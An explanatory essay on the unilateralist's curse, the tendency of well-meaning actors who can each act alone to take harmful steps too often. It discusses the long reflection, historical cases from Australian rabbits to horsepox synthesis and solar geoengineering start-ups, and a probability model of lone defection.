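# The unilateralist's curse and lone defection from collective restraint

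## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group of well-meaning actors to take a harmful step too often when any one of them can take it alone, on its own judgment. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with a hypothetical case. Each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. They decide separately, and nineteen decline. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the harms and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

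Under this arrangement, the decision falls to whichever nation thinks most highly of the idea. That nation may be right and the other nineteen governments too timid, but there is a general reason to distrust its estimate.

### The argument

The curse concerns a group of actors, which may be persons, firms, states or AI systems, each able to take the step without anyone's help or consent. One act is enough. Once a single nation has released the particles, for example, the others cannot reverse the change in temperature by abstaining. The step has some true value for the common good, which is the same whoever takes it, but nobody knows that value, so each actor has to estimate it. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and an actor takes the step if its own estimate is positive.

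The step therefore happens whenever the highest estimate in the group is positive, however low the rest are. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high. If twenty judges make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is on average nearly two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the errors spread) above the truth, so at least one judge will nearly always think a mildly harmful step is good.

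Mistakes in the other direction do not make up for this, because if one actor is too cautious to take a good step, somebody less cautious will very probably take it anyway, whereas a single over-confident actor is enough to bring about a bad one. The bias also grows with the number of actors capable of taking the step. In the five-actor case that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor has about one chance in six of mistaking a certain harmful step for a good one, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is above one half.

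The same spread of opinion does no harm when a group decides by its average. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) is the classic argument for trusting groups. It shows that if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the group's verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of that theorem, because adding members improves the average estimate but pushes the highest one further from the truth. Twenty nations would probably make a better decision about sulphate cooling than one nation would if they put it to a vote, but a worse one if each were free to act alone.

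In this model, every actor wants what is best for all, and they disagree only about what that is. Their errors are symmetrical, so the problem doesn't depend on anyone being optimistic by temperament. Even twenty conscientious, level-headed governments would have it. More accurate judgment would reduce the problem, because the highest estimate would exceed the true value by less. Actors could also reduce it by discounting their own enthusiasm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the principle of conformity and recommend that an actor lower its chance of acting alone far enough to remove the group's bias.

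The paper's clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting little harm and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The case fits the unilateralist's curse only loosely, because it is unclear how many other landowners had considered introducing rabbits and decided against it, and Austin seems to have been thinking of his sport at least as much as of the common good. It does show that a small act by an ordinary person can be enough to cause widespread damage.

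### Auctions, free riding and races

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Several bidders estimate the value of the same object, such as an oil field, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has overpaid. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that all the other bidders thought the object was not worth the price. The statistics are the same in both curses, but a bidder who overpays bears the loss himself, while a nation that wrongly cools the planet harms everyone, including the nineteen nations that judged correctly.

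The curse is nearly the opposite of free riding, though the two are easy to confuse. Free riding occurs when a shared benefit is expensive to provide and each actor would rather others paid for it, so the group gets too little of it. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on space governance from the research organisation Forethought, predicts free riding among settled star systems that have no common authority to tax them, because nobody would pay for large-scale science or a joint defence. Climate policy involves both problems. Cutting carbon emissions is expensive and each nation benefits from the others' cuts, so nations cut too little. One nation could afford sulphate cooling on its own, so it may happen when it should not.

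A race differs from the unilateralist's curse in that an actor moves because it expects its rivals to move, and it may do so with a perfectly accurate view of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human) and derives a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational actors deploy early although the expected value of doing so is negative. In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the racers, and it widens the gap between the point at which they deploy and the point at which deployment would be best for society. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats each state's policy as the best response to its rival's, but finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium where states regard ruin as worse than losing to the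 rival.

A racer who learns that all its rivals have stopped loses its main reason to hurry. But an actor who sincerely believes that the step would benefit everyone still has its reason to take it, and the case for doing so seems even stronger if nobody else will.

Real decisions mix these motives. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could sustain a chain reaction and produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He resolved to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a possible instance of the curse. But Rotblat spoke because he was worried about a rival, as someone in a race would be, and he later came to think that he had overestimated the German threat. He left the Manhattan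 Project, the American effort to build the bomb.

### When one refusal is enough

The same reasoning applies in reverse, when one party can block something that requires everyone's cooperation. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) recounts a Norse story that it traces to the medieval Icelandic writer Snorri Sturluson. The goddess of the underworld promises to release the beloved god Baldr if all things, alive and dead, shed a tear for him. All of them do except one giantess, Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

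In a blocking case like this one, the member with the lowest estimate of a step's value decides. The lowest of several estimates tends to be too low, so the group takes good steps too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues point to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto any non-procedural resolution. The Soviet Union used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the United Nations, the United States has blocked resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. Much of this is national interest, to which the argument about honest error does not apply, but some of it may be honest disagreement. The United States said it vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements because the text would hinder peace talks, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether that was the real reason.

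Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can take a step, or block it, whatever the others want. The definition includes both cases because they have the same structure, with acting and blocking reversed. This matters to anybody designing a restraint, because an obvious way to prevent lone action is to require everyone's consent, which replaces a bias towards acting with a bias against it.

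### The long reflection

The long reflection is perhaps the most demanding restraint anyone has seriously proposed. It is a period in which humanity, having survived its worst dangers, puts off irreversible choices while it works out what it ought to do. The idea comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the 2018 interviews in which MacAskill explained it. MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to have good things in life. People today probably hold views that their descendants will find equally appalling. It would therefore be rash to decide the whole future on present opinion, and a delay that seems enormous now would be brief compared with the billions of years that may follow.

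In the three-stage sequence that Ord proposes, described in *What is existential security*, humanity would first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of a catastrophe that destroys its long-term potential is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, and after that try to achieve its potential. The reference entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths for this period, from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill has since treated the long reflection, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), as one candidate for a broader type of waystation, a state of society from which people could find their way to an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is.

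The restraint would be narrower than its name suggests. People would have to forgo only irreversible steps, meaning actions whose main effects nobody can later undo without unacceptable sacrifice, and only until they had good grounds to think a step was not a great mistake. Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue, and he compares the period to the Renaissance. In *The Precipice* (2020), he asks only that people be confident enough in the broad shape of their aim before each bold and potentially irreversible action, not that they finish their philosophy first.

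Discussions of the period often raise four such steps, and the case for calling them irreversible is stronger for some than for others. It is strongest for launching self-replicating probes, because it rests on physics. A self-replicating probe is a small spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. If somebody launches one at close to the speed of light, a pursuer who sets out later cannot catch it, and because the universe is expanding, some destinations eventually pass out of reach. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that sending such craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other reachable galaxies would take as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. An hour of the sun's output is roughly two billion years of humanity's present energy use, so the full programme is far beyond any actor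 alive today. A lone defector would need far less, because one probe that reaches one star can build the rest. If a settled star system is also much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks plausible, whoever arrives first may hold it indefinitely.

A message to extraterrestrials is also physically irreversible, though on a smaller scale, because nobody can overtake a radio signal. If anyone is listening, the message may reveal something that humanity would have preferred to withhold in a later encounter, or create an impression of humanity that is hard to change. Nobody knows whether anyone is listening, so sending the message could be irreversible and still have no consequences.

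If people cannot correct an AI, its own competence makes reversal difficult. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. MacAskill describes how a ruling power might do this. It would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. He also warns against a gentler version, in which people tell an obedient AI to find out what is right and then do it. This would settle the question of what is right, which the long reflection is supposed to keep open.

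Changes to minds are the most speculative of the four. MacAskill imagines a zealot who alters his own brain, or his own code if he is a digital person, so that no evidence could shake his faith. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher combined with a wish to keep that wish. People who fix their minds in this way threaten the world's future only if they also hold power for a very long time or design the next generation to agree with them.

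### Why one defector is enough

The curse bears on the long reflection because collective restraint requires every capable actor to hold off. A single probe launch ends it, and the others can't undo the launch by continuing to wait. Even if each actor is very unlikely to defect, with many actors over a long time it is close to certain that at least one will. Forethought makes this point about settled space, where a few harms, such as the deliberate creation of suffering on an astronomical scale, would need only one rogue star system.

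A reader of MichaelA's collection asked in 2020 how anyone could stop people from taking such steps unilaterally, and added that a totalitarian world government could do it but was presumably not what the proponents had in mind. MichaelA answered that probably nobody had a detailed solution, but found some hope in the order of events, since a humanity that had reached existential security would already have learned to prevent lone actors from causing catastrophe. That is perhaps less reassuring than it seems, because plenty of decent people may want to settle the stars, while almost everyone wants to prevent a plague. The economist Robin Hanson calls the whole proposal "spectacularly bad" in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. One standing objection is that the enforcement needed to keep every actor in line would itself be a grave danger and might never end.

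How much enforcement a restraint needs depends on who would break it. In the model, that actor is a mistaken altruist, a person or government that shares everyone else's aim but overestimates the value of the step and would later regret taking it. Better evidence might change the altruist's mind. Learning about the curse might too, since an altruist that finds all its peers have declined has a reason to doubt its own estimate.

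An actor with different values may not be mistaken about anything. Someone who believes that every century of delay wastes a vast amount of possible happiness may predict the results of a launch as accurately as its opponents do, and welcome them. So may a believer who is sure that further reflection could not improve their doctrine. Telling such people that the most favourable estimate tends to be too high will not persuade them to hold back, because they disagree about what counts as favourable. A compromise might persuade them if it gave them enough of what they want.

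The opportunist may agree that the step is bad for the world and take it anyway for its own gain. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead could make its superiority permanent by seizing resources in space, where the available energy is about a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Showing an opportunist that the step is harmful does little to stop it, because its decision depends on whether the attempt would succeed and whether the gain would be worth the effort.

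The statistical argument covers only altruists who are mistaken, but the same selection effect applies to any trait that varies among actors. Where one act is enough to break a restraint, the restraint is only as strong as the commitment of the actor who most wants to break it, whether that actor is driven by misjudgment, ideology or self-interest. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because an opportunist has every reason to talk like an altruist. An altruist may also come to hold other values over the years, as the debate turns against them and their hopes for the reflection fade.

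## Recognizing when one actor's step can undo everyone's restraint

Many rash decisions by one person are not examples of the unilateralist's curse. Anyone who has to maintain a collective restraint, or judge whether it will hold, can use five questions to determine whether one actor could break it alone.

1. Can more than one actor take the step?
2. Is one act enough?
3. Do the actors disagree about the step because some of them are mistaken, or because they want different things?
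4. Can others stop the act, or undo it afterwards?
5. Do laws, costs or fear already hold the actors back?

If only one actor can take the step, the outcome depends on that actor's judgment, however optimistic the others are. If the result requires many acts, a single enthusiast changes little. The remedy also depends on why the actors disagree, since better evidence resolves only disagreements that come from mistakes.

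The curse can arise even when the step is reversible. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group that can reverse a bad act still wastes resources on reversing it, may notice the damage late, and may end up in a tug-of-war between the two sides. But it can recover, unlike a group facing an irreversible step.

The basic model of the unilateralist's curse includes no restraints on acting alone, so it is easy to overlook the ones that exist. A real actor may need money, staff, a permit and a willingness to be hated. Bostrom and colleagues concede that where such restraints are already strong, the curse may bring the amount of lone action closer to the right level. They suspect that these restraints have weakened in science, where honours go to whoever is first.

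### Rabbits that everyone wanted

Many people could release rabbits in nineteenth-century Australia, and many did. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, trace the first five rabbits to the fleet that founded Sydney in 1788. Settlers bred rabbits and moved them around the country for the next seventy years. Most were tame, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and their colonies died out or did not spread. The 24 rabbits that reached Thomas Austin at Christmas 1859 included wild ones from around his family's property in England.

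Alves and colleagues compared the genes of 62 rabbits from mainland Australia and found that 57 of them, from places thousands of kilometres apart, belonged to one closely related group. The genetic and historical evidence together points to Austin's shipment as the source, and those rabbits' wild ancestry probably explains why they spread when the others had not. By 1865 Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate. The rabbits spread about 100 kilometres a year. Nobody has undone the release, and the feral population is 150 million or more, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*.

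One act was enough and it was irreversible, but there was no restraint for Austin to break. Another landowner, Thomas Holt, also imported rabbits for sport, according to Australian National University's *Life sentences Australia's rabbits*. Scientific opinion also favoured importing animals. Biodiversity Heritage Library's *If it Lives, We Want It* (2018) describes the Acclimatisation Society of Victoria, which was run by the colony's most eminent scientists and set out to import useful species. Its first president thought the native animals were good for "a little sport and an occasional meal". Had the landowners of Victoria voted on Austin's plan, they would very probably have approved it. Because the whole colony shared the mistake, following the median colonist's judgment instead of the keenest one's would not have helped.

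A run of lone acts without consequences is weak evidence that the next one will be safe if it differs in a way nobody has thought to check. Seventy years of harmless rabbit releases could have misled a sensible person into thinking that one more batch was safe.

### Secrets

Publishing a secret comes closer to the model, because one disclosure is enough and nobody can make the world forget it.

In 1939 Joseph Rotblat decided to keep quiet about the chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that physicists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. In New York the physicist Leo Szilard was asking colleagues in several countries to withhold their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in *Nature* that spring, partly, it seems, because they feared losing the credit. Within days, physicists in Germany were writing to their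 government about uranium. Szilard's colleagues then published as well.

That makes Joliot-Curie a better example of a lone defector than Rotblat. Several groups could publish, most of those Szilard approached were willing to wait, and one refusal ended the arrangement. By the time Rotblat confided in his colleagues, the basic fact was already in print. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working separately from Rotblat, wrote the 1940 memorandum that historians usually credit with starting the British bomb project, so Rotblat's silence probably would not have prevented it.

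Bostrom and colleagues write that in the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and that each had chosen not to reveal it. (Five had tested one by then.) Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and decided to publish it. They accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build hydrogen bombs, but thought the benefit outweighed that risk.

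In March 1979, at the US government's request, a court blocked a magazine from publishing the article. An injunction of this kind is about as strong a restraint as a democracy can impose, but it lasted only six months. In September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. The injunction had restrained only the magazine, so others could still publish. It is still unclear whether the article did any harm, and nobody has shown that it helped a country build a bomb.

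The source of the disagreement is less clear in this case, because the two sides might have disagreed even if they had predicted the same consequences. The governments had a selfish reason for silence, since each was safer if fewer countries had the weapon, and the magazine cared more than they did about public control of nuclear policy.

The horsepox synthesis is harder to classify. Horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, no longer circulates in nature. In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta ordered DNA fragments by post, assembled the horsepox genome from them and produced an infectious virus. Tonix, a New York pharmaceutical company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). Critics objected that publication would show others how to recreate smallpox, which survives only in official stocks.

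In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asks whether synthesizing the horsepox virus was an instance of the unilateralist's curse. If one scientist in a hundred pursues research that should be left alone, the other ninety-nine cannot prevent the consequences by holding back. The case fits well in these respects because other poxvirus laboratories could probably have attempted the synthesis, and one success was enough to show that it worked.

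The journals were in the same position as the laboratories. Two rejected the paper, though not necessarily because they thought it was dangerous, and a third published it in January 2018. An author can keep submitting until some editor agrees, so safety review by journals is also a unilateralist situation unless the journals follow a common rule.

Specialists disagreed about whether the step was harmful. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, argue that such experiments remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of malicious actor. If they are right, the outlier may have judged correctly, but this protection weakens as more people acquire the skill. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, despite the public argument that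 the first synthesis had provoked. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observes that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### Edited embryos and messages to the stars

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Many fertility clinics and laboratories had the equipment to try it. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit had called such a step irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. His peers condemned him almost unanimously, but by the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, a third edited child had been born.

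He Jiankui's editing of embryos that became three children did not undo everyone else's restraint, though it resembles the unilateralist's curse in that many actors were capable, nearly all agreed not to act, and one acted anyway. The children may pass on the change, so it could be permanent for them and their descendants, but it does not noticeably alter the human gene pool. It also put no pressure on other laboratories to follow. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, his plan came to nothing. The rule survived He Jiankui's violation, whereas a restraint on launching probes would not survive a single launch.

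Any group with access to a powerful radio transmitter can send a message to extraterrestrials, even if everyone else refrains. In 1974 astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico beamed a three-minute message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, and Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that revealing humanity's existence was dangerous. Later senders chose nearer targets. In 2017 METI International, an organization that promotes such messages, transmitted from Norway towards Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. Two years earlier a group of scientists and entrepreneurs had asked everyone to wait for a worldwide discussion, but METI International could transmit without their consent, and no binding law required it.

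The disagreement also seems to fit the unilateralist's curse, since both sides want humanity to be safe and differ about who might be listening. It is less clear that a message adds any risk, because radar and television signals have been leaking into space for decades. Opponents of sending messages reply that a focused beam is much easier to detect. Nothing has come of the transmissions so far, and a reply from Luyten's Star could not arrive before about 2042.

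### Balloons and particles in the stratosphere

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to the public. Poulin recounts in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* that the company began in Mexico in 2022 without consulting the authorities. After a second round of launches, the Mexican government announced that it would ban the practice, and the company moved to Nevada and California. Most researchers and environmentalists oppose the company, and some researchers fear that it discredits their work.

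That fear was reasonable. Daly and his co-authors note in *“Make Sunsets” in Mexico* that Mexico's proposed ban covered all solar geoengineering experiments, including research. One company's launch provoked a rule that would bind scientists who had nothing to do with it.

Make Sunsets, though, is too small to threaten the climate. It has released more than 160 balloons and 140 kilograms of sulphur dioxide since February 2023, according to SRM360's *Make Sunsets*. The company claims that one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. If so, everything it has released would offset the warming from about two minutes of the world's emissions for one year. The sulphur also falls out of the stratosphere within a year or two. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025, but the launches continued into 2026. They may end for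 lack of money before regulators stop them. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

Stardust Solutions matters more because it is trying to build something that would work at full scale. The Israeli-American company has raised $75 million to develop a reflective particle and a way to disperse it. It says it will not act alone. When it announced its largest funding round, Meyer (2025) reported in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that its chief executive had said deployment would have to wait for governments to authorize it. In April 2026 the company published a voluntary code of conduct. According to Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, its leaders have consistently said they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government decided it was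 safe and necessary. The chief executive also told DW that the company would work only with governments that have adequate rules.

*A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes a 2023 Stardust presentation to investors that proposed full-scale deployment as early as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says this no longer reflects its thinking. In September it was still describing its work as research and development, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026).

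If Stardust keeps its word, it is not a lone defector. But the pledge, as Hiar reports it, requires only one willing national government. The most enthusiastic qualifying government would then decide, and countries that could never have developed a system might be able to obtain a finished one. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws moves the unilateralist situation up a level, from companies to states. Who checks the pledge also matters. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that works for fair decisions about solar geoengineering, told Hiar that the company cannot define safety by its own standards and then certify that it has met them.

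### Do institutions already contain the problem?

Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but doubts that it matters in most of life, because societies have met similar problems before and built institutions to deal with them. His example is a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Because many competitors are also screening molecules, the researcher might worry about being the over-optimistic one. Armstrong thinks they should pass the molecule on anyway, because drug development has many later stages meant to catch dangers. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. He also thinks a single city is very unlikely to begin a geoengineering project of global consequence against the wishes of the rest of the world. He expects long and tedious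 international negotiations in which the parties would share their estimates.

Armstrong makes three exceptions. The first is tail risks, meaning small chances of extreme harm. Such harm is too rare for institutions to learn from. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended their work by citing internal reviews developed for ordinary experiments. Estimates of tail risks also rest more on models than on data, so they vary widely, and the most favourable one may be far from the truth. The second exception is weakly regulated fields. When lead was added to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way of catching the harm. The third is new technologies, especially where a large company can reach a great many people before any regulator responds. Armstrong considers future artificial intelligence an example of all three.

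Institutions responded in most of the recent cases, but they were late. Mexico announced its ban after the balloons had gone up, and the Chinese court convicted He after the children were born. A late response can be enough when the damage is small or when punishment discourages imitators. Armstrong's malaria researcher can be optimistic because somebody else will test the drug before it reaches the public. Nobody can test a probe after its launch, and an institution cannot learn from a mistake it can make only once. A launch would also be a tail risk in a new and barely regulated field. Armstrong's reply therefore exempts a great many everyday situations from the curse, but not the long reflection.

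Joshua Horton, a researcher on the politics of geoengineering, offers a different reassurance in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011). The paper argues that the fear of a state cooling the planet on its own is largely misplaced, because the strategic situation pushes states towards cooperation. In an email to colleagues before the article appeared, Horton stressed that a programme would succeed only if other states chose not to deploy countermeasures. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018) examines counter-geoengineering, the use of such countermeasures to cancel the cooling by technical means.

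Horton argued in SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024) that a rational government would look for partners before attempting large-scale sulphate cooling. The project would need a fleet of specialized high-altitude aircraft, tens of billions of dollars a year, and bases in both hemispheres to avoid disrupting tropical rainfall. Only about ten states have the aerospace industry for it. The benefits would be uncertain, take years to arrive and go to everyone, while the deployer alone would soon face sanctions, diplomatic isolation or even military strikes. If Horton is right, Bostrom and colleagues' example of twenty independent nations is unrealistic, and Armstrong's worry that most cities could afford such a project is even less realistic.

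The argument is convincing for small states and companies but weaker for great powers. Horton himself thinks the United States and China could arguably withstand the pressure. Parker also reports the view that there might be few ways to stop a powerful state determined to go ahead.

Retaliation is a plausible deterrent to sulphate cooling because the aircraft have to keep flying for years. That gives other states time to notice, threaten and intervene, and the particles soon fall out of the air if the flights stop. Other states can still safely stop the flights in the early years, but waiting is risky because a sudden halt after decades of cooling would let temperatures rise rapidly.

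A probe launch could be over before other states had time to meet. Punishing the people responsible would not bring the probe back, and a launcher who sincerely believed it would benefit everyone might be willing to go to prison for it. The threat of punishment could still deter someone who valued their own comfort and expected to be identified. But Horton's reassurance depends on others being able to make the project fail, and they can't do that once the probe has launched at close to the speed of light.

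### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are poor evidence of how often restraint fails, because nearly all of them became famous when somebody acted. A virologist who thinks of an experiment, worries about it and drops it publishes nothing. Suppose that a hundred laboratories could have made horsepox and one did. The public record would look the same if only three could have, but the defection rate would be one in three instead of one in a hundred. To measure the rate, somebody would have to list the capable actors before any of them acted, then count how many did.

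Some successful restraint does leave a record, usually because the people involved had announced their plans. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a well-known moratorium on recombinant DNA research. In solar geoengineering, Poulin reports that Harvard researchers abandoned a plan to release chalk particles from a balloon in 2024, after years of opposition, and that the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test of sea-salt sprays the same year. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* is a better guide than a list of scandals because it includes cancelled projects. But it cannot include experiments that nobody proposed, and people who announce their plans are probably easier to stop than those who don't.

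Lone acts that came to nothing are also easy to miss. Historians looked into the tame rabbits of the 1790s only because of what happened after 1859. Bostrom and colleagues suspect an opposite bias too, since people may remember the rare lone act that succeeded brilliantly and forget a larger number of modest failures. If a lone act destroyed civilization, nobody would be left to record it. Nobody can calculate the net effect of these distortions, so the historical cases show that a single actor can break a restraint but cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

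Restraint can also weaken before anybody breaks it. A few years ago hundreds of researchers signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). They were still deeply divided over deployment. The meeting may be better evidence of whether the restraint will last than another balloon from Make Sunsets, even though it wouldn't count as a defection.

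## Estimating the chance that someone acts

The record of past defections is not enough to calculate a rate, so an estimate of the danger has to start from the number of actors, how accurately they judge, and how bad the step actually is. Bostrom and colleagues combine these in a short formula for actors who all want the same thing. Conflicting aims require a different model, which economists have tested on students playing for money.

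### The formula

Call the true value of the step V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors sees V* plus a random error, and takes the step if the result is positive. An actor facing a harmful step therefore goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift V* above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that one actor goes wrong is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

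Each actor refrains with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, all N refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that someone acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors' errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and a step has V* = −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error of judgment. For example, if governments usually misjudge the value of cooling the planet by a trillion dollars, this step would do a trillion dollars of net harm. An actor takes the step only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 15.9% of the time. The chance that all five refrain is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 42.2%, so the chance that someone acts is 57.8%. With twenty actors it is 96.8%. With four it is 49.9%, so Bostrom and colleagues are very slightly off when they write that it passes 50% at four.

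The same calculation for worse steps and larger groups gives these chances that someone acts:

| True value of the step | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.9% | 37% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% | 74% |

The group rarely fails to take a good step. At V* = +1, the chance that all five actors are too cautious to take it is about one in ten thousand.

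### What drives the result

A very harmful step is less likely to be taken than a mildly harmful one, because each actor is less likely to mistake it for a good one. If the step's true value, V*, is −1, the chance that at least one actor takes it reaches one half with about four actors. Reaching one half takes about 30 actors at −2 and more than 500 at −3.

A restraint that protects well against disaster among a few actors may protect very little among many. Among five actors, the mildly harmful step (V* = −1) has the highest expected harm, meaning the chance that someone takes it multiplied by the harm it does. The figure is 0.58, compared with 0.22 at V* = −2 and 0.02 at −3. Among a thousand actors the order is reversed, and the worst step has the highest expected harm, at 2.2.

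The accuracy of judgment matters even more than the number of actors. The formula depends only on the ratio of the harm to the spread of errors, so halving everyone's errors has the same effect as doubling the harm. In the five-actor case, it cuts the chance that someone acts from 57.8% to 10.9%, while excluding four of the five actors would cut it only to 15.9%. If the errors were twice as large, the chance would be 84%. Estimates of the tail risks that Armstrong singles out vary widely, which raises the chance that someone acts despite those risks.

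The number of actors is the number of people or groups that can each act without anyone else's consent, which may differ from the number of organizations. If any of ten researchers in a laboratory could post a dangerous genetic sequence online, the laboratory counts as ten actors. A government that needs the agreement of several ministries counts as one actor, and its judgment is probably fairly accurate.

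V* is harder to estimate, because the actors disagree about it. Anyone using the formula has to put in their own estimate, which is as fallible as anyone else's. An alternative is to estimate p directly by asking informed people whether they would go ahead. If one in a hundred would, the chance that someone acts is 18% with twenty actors and 63% with a hundred. But surveys measure small values of p poorly. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the chance with a hundred actors would be under 10%, and distinguishing the two values of p would take several hundred honest answers.

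### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that all actors are equally skilled. Suppose instead that four of the five make errors half as large as before, while the fifth makes errors twice as large. At V* = −1, there is a 9% chance that at least one of the four more accurate actors acts. Including the fifth raises the chance that someone acts to 37%. An estimate based on the skill of a typical actor would therefore miss most of the risk.

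The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare, but they may be more common when people judge unprecedented events. Under a distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the chance that at least one of a hundred actors takes a step at V* = −3 rises from 13% to 50%. In the five-actor case at V* = −1, the chance falls from 58% to 38%, because more of the errors are small. The low probabilities in the table's bottom row are therefore the least reliable.

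Errors may also lean one way. If all five actors overrate the step by half a standard deviation, the chance that someone acts rises from 58% to 84%. If they underrate it by the same amount, the chance falls to 29%. There is some reason to expect a favourable lean. Bostrom and colleagues observe, while discussing who should get a vote, that some actors are unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. Where that has happened, the actors who can still take the step are disproportionately those who favour it.

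Fear of blame can make people less likely to act. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. As in the formula, everyone who could bring about a risky event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. Participants often went ahead when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also sometimes passed up an event that looked desirable because they disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often, but aversion to responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

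This suggests that p depends partly on N, although the formula treats them as independent. If each actor feels less responsible in a larger group, the danger grows faster with N than the table shows. The result for small groups is encouraging for a long reflection in which only a few actors could launch a probe. Still, hypothetical scenarios and games for small sums may be a poor guide to how anyone would behave with the whole future at stake.

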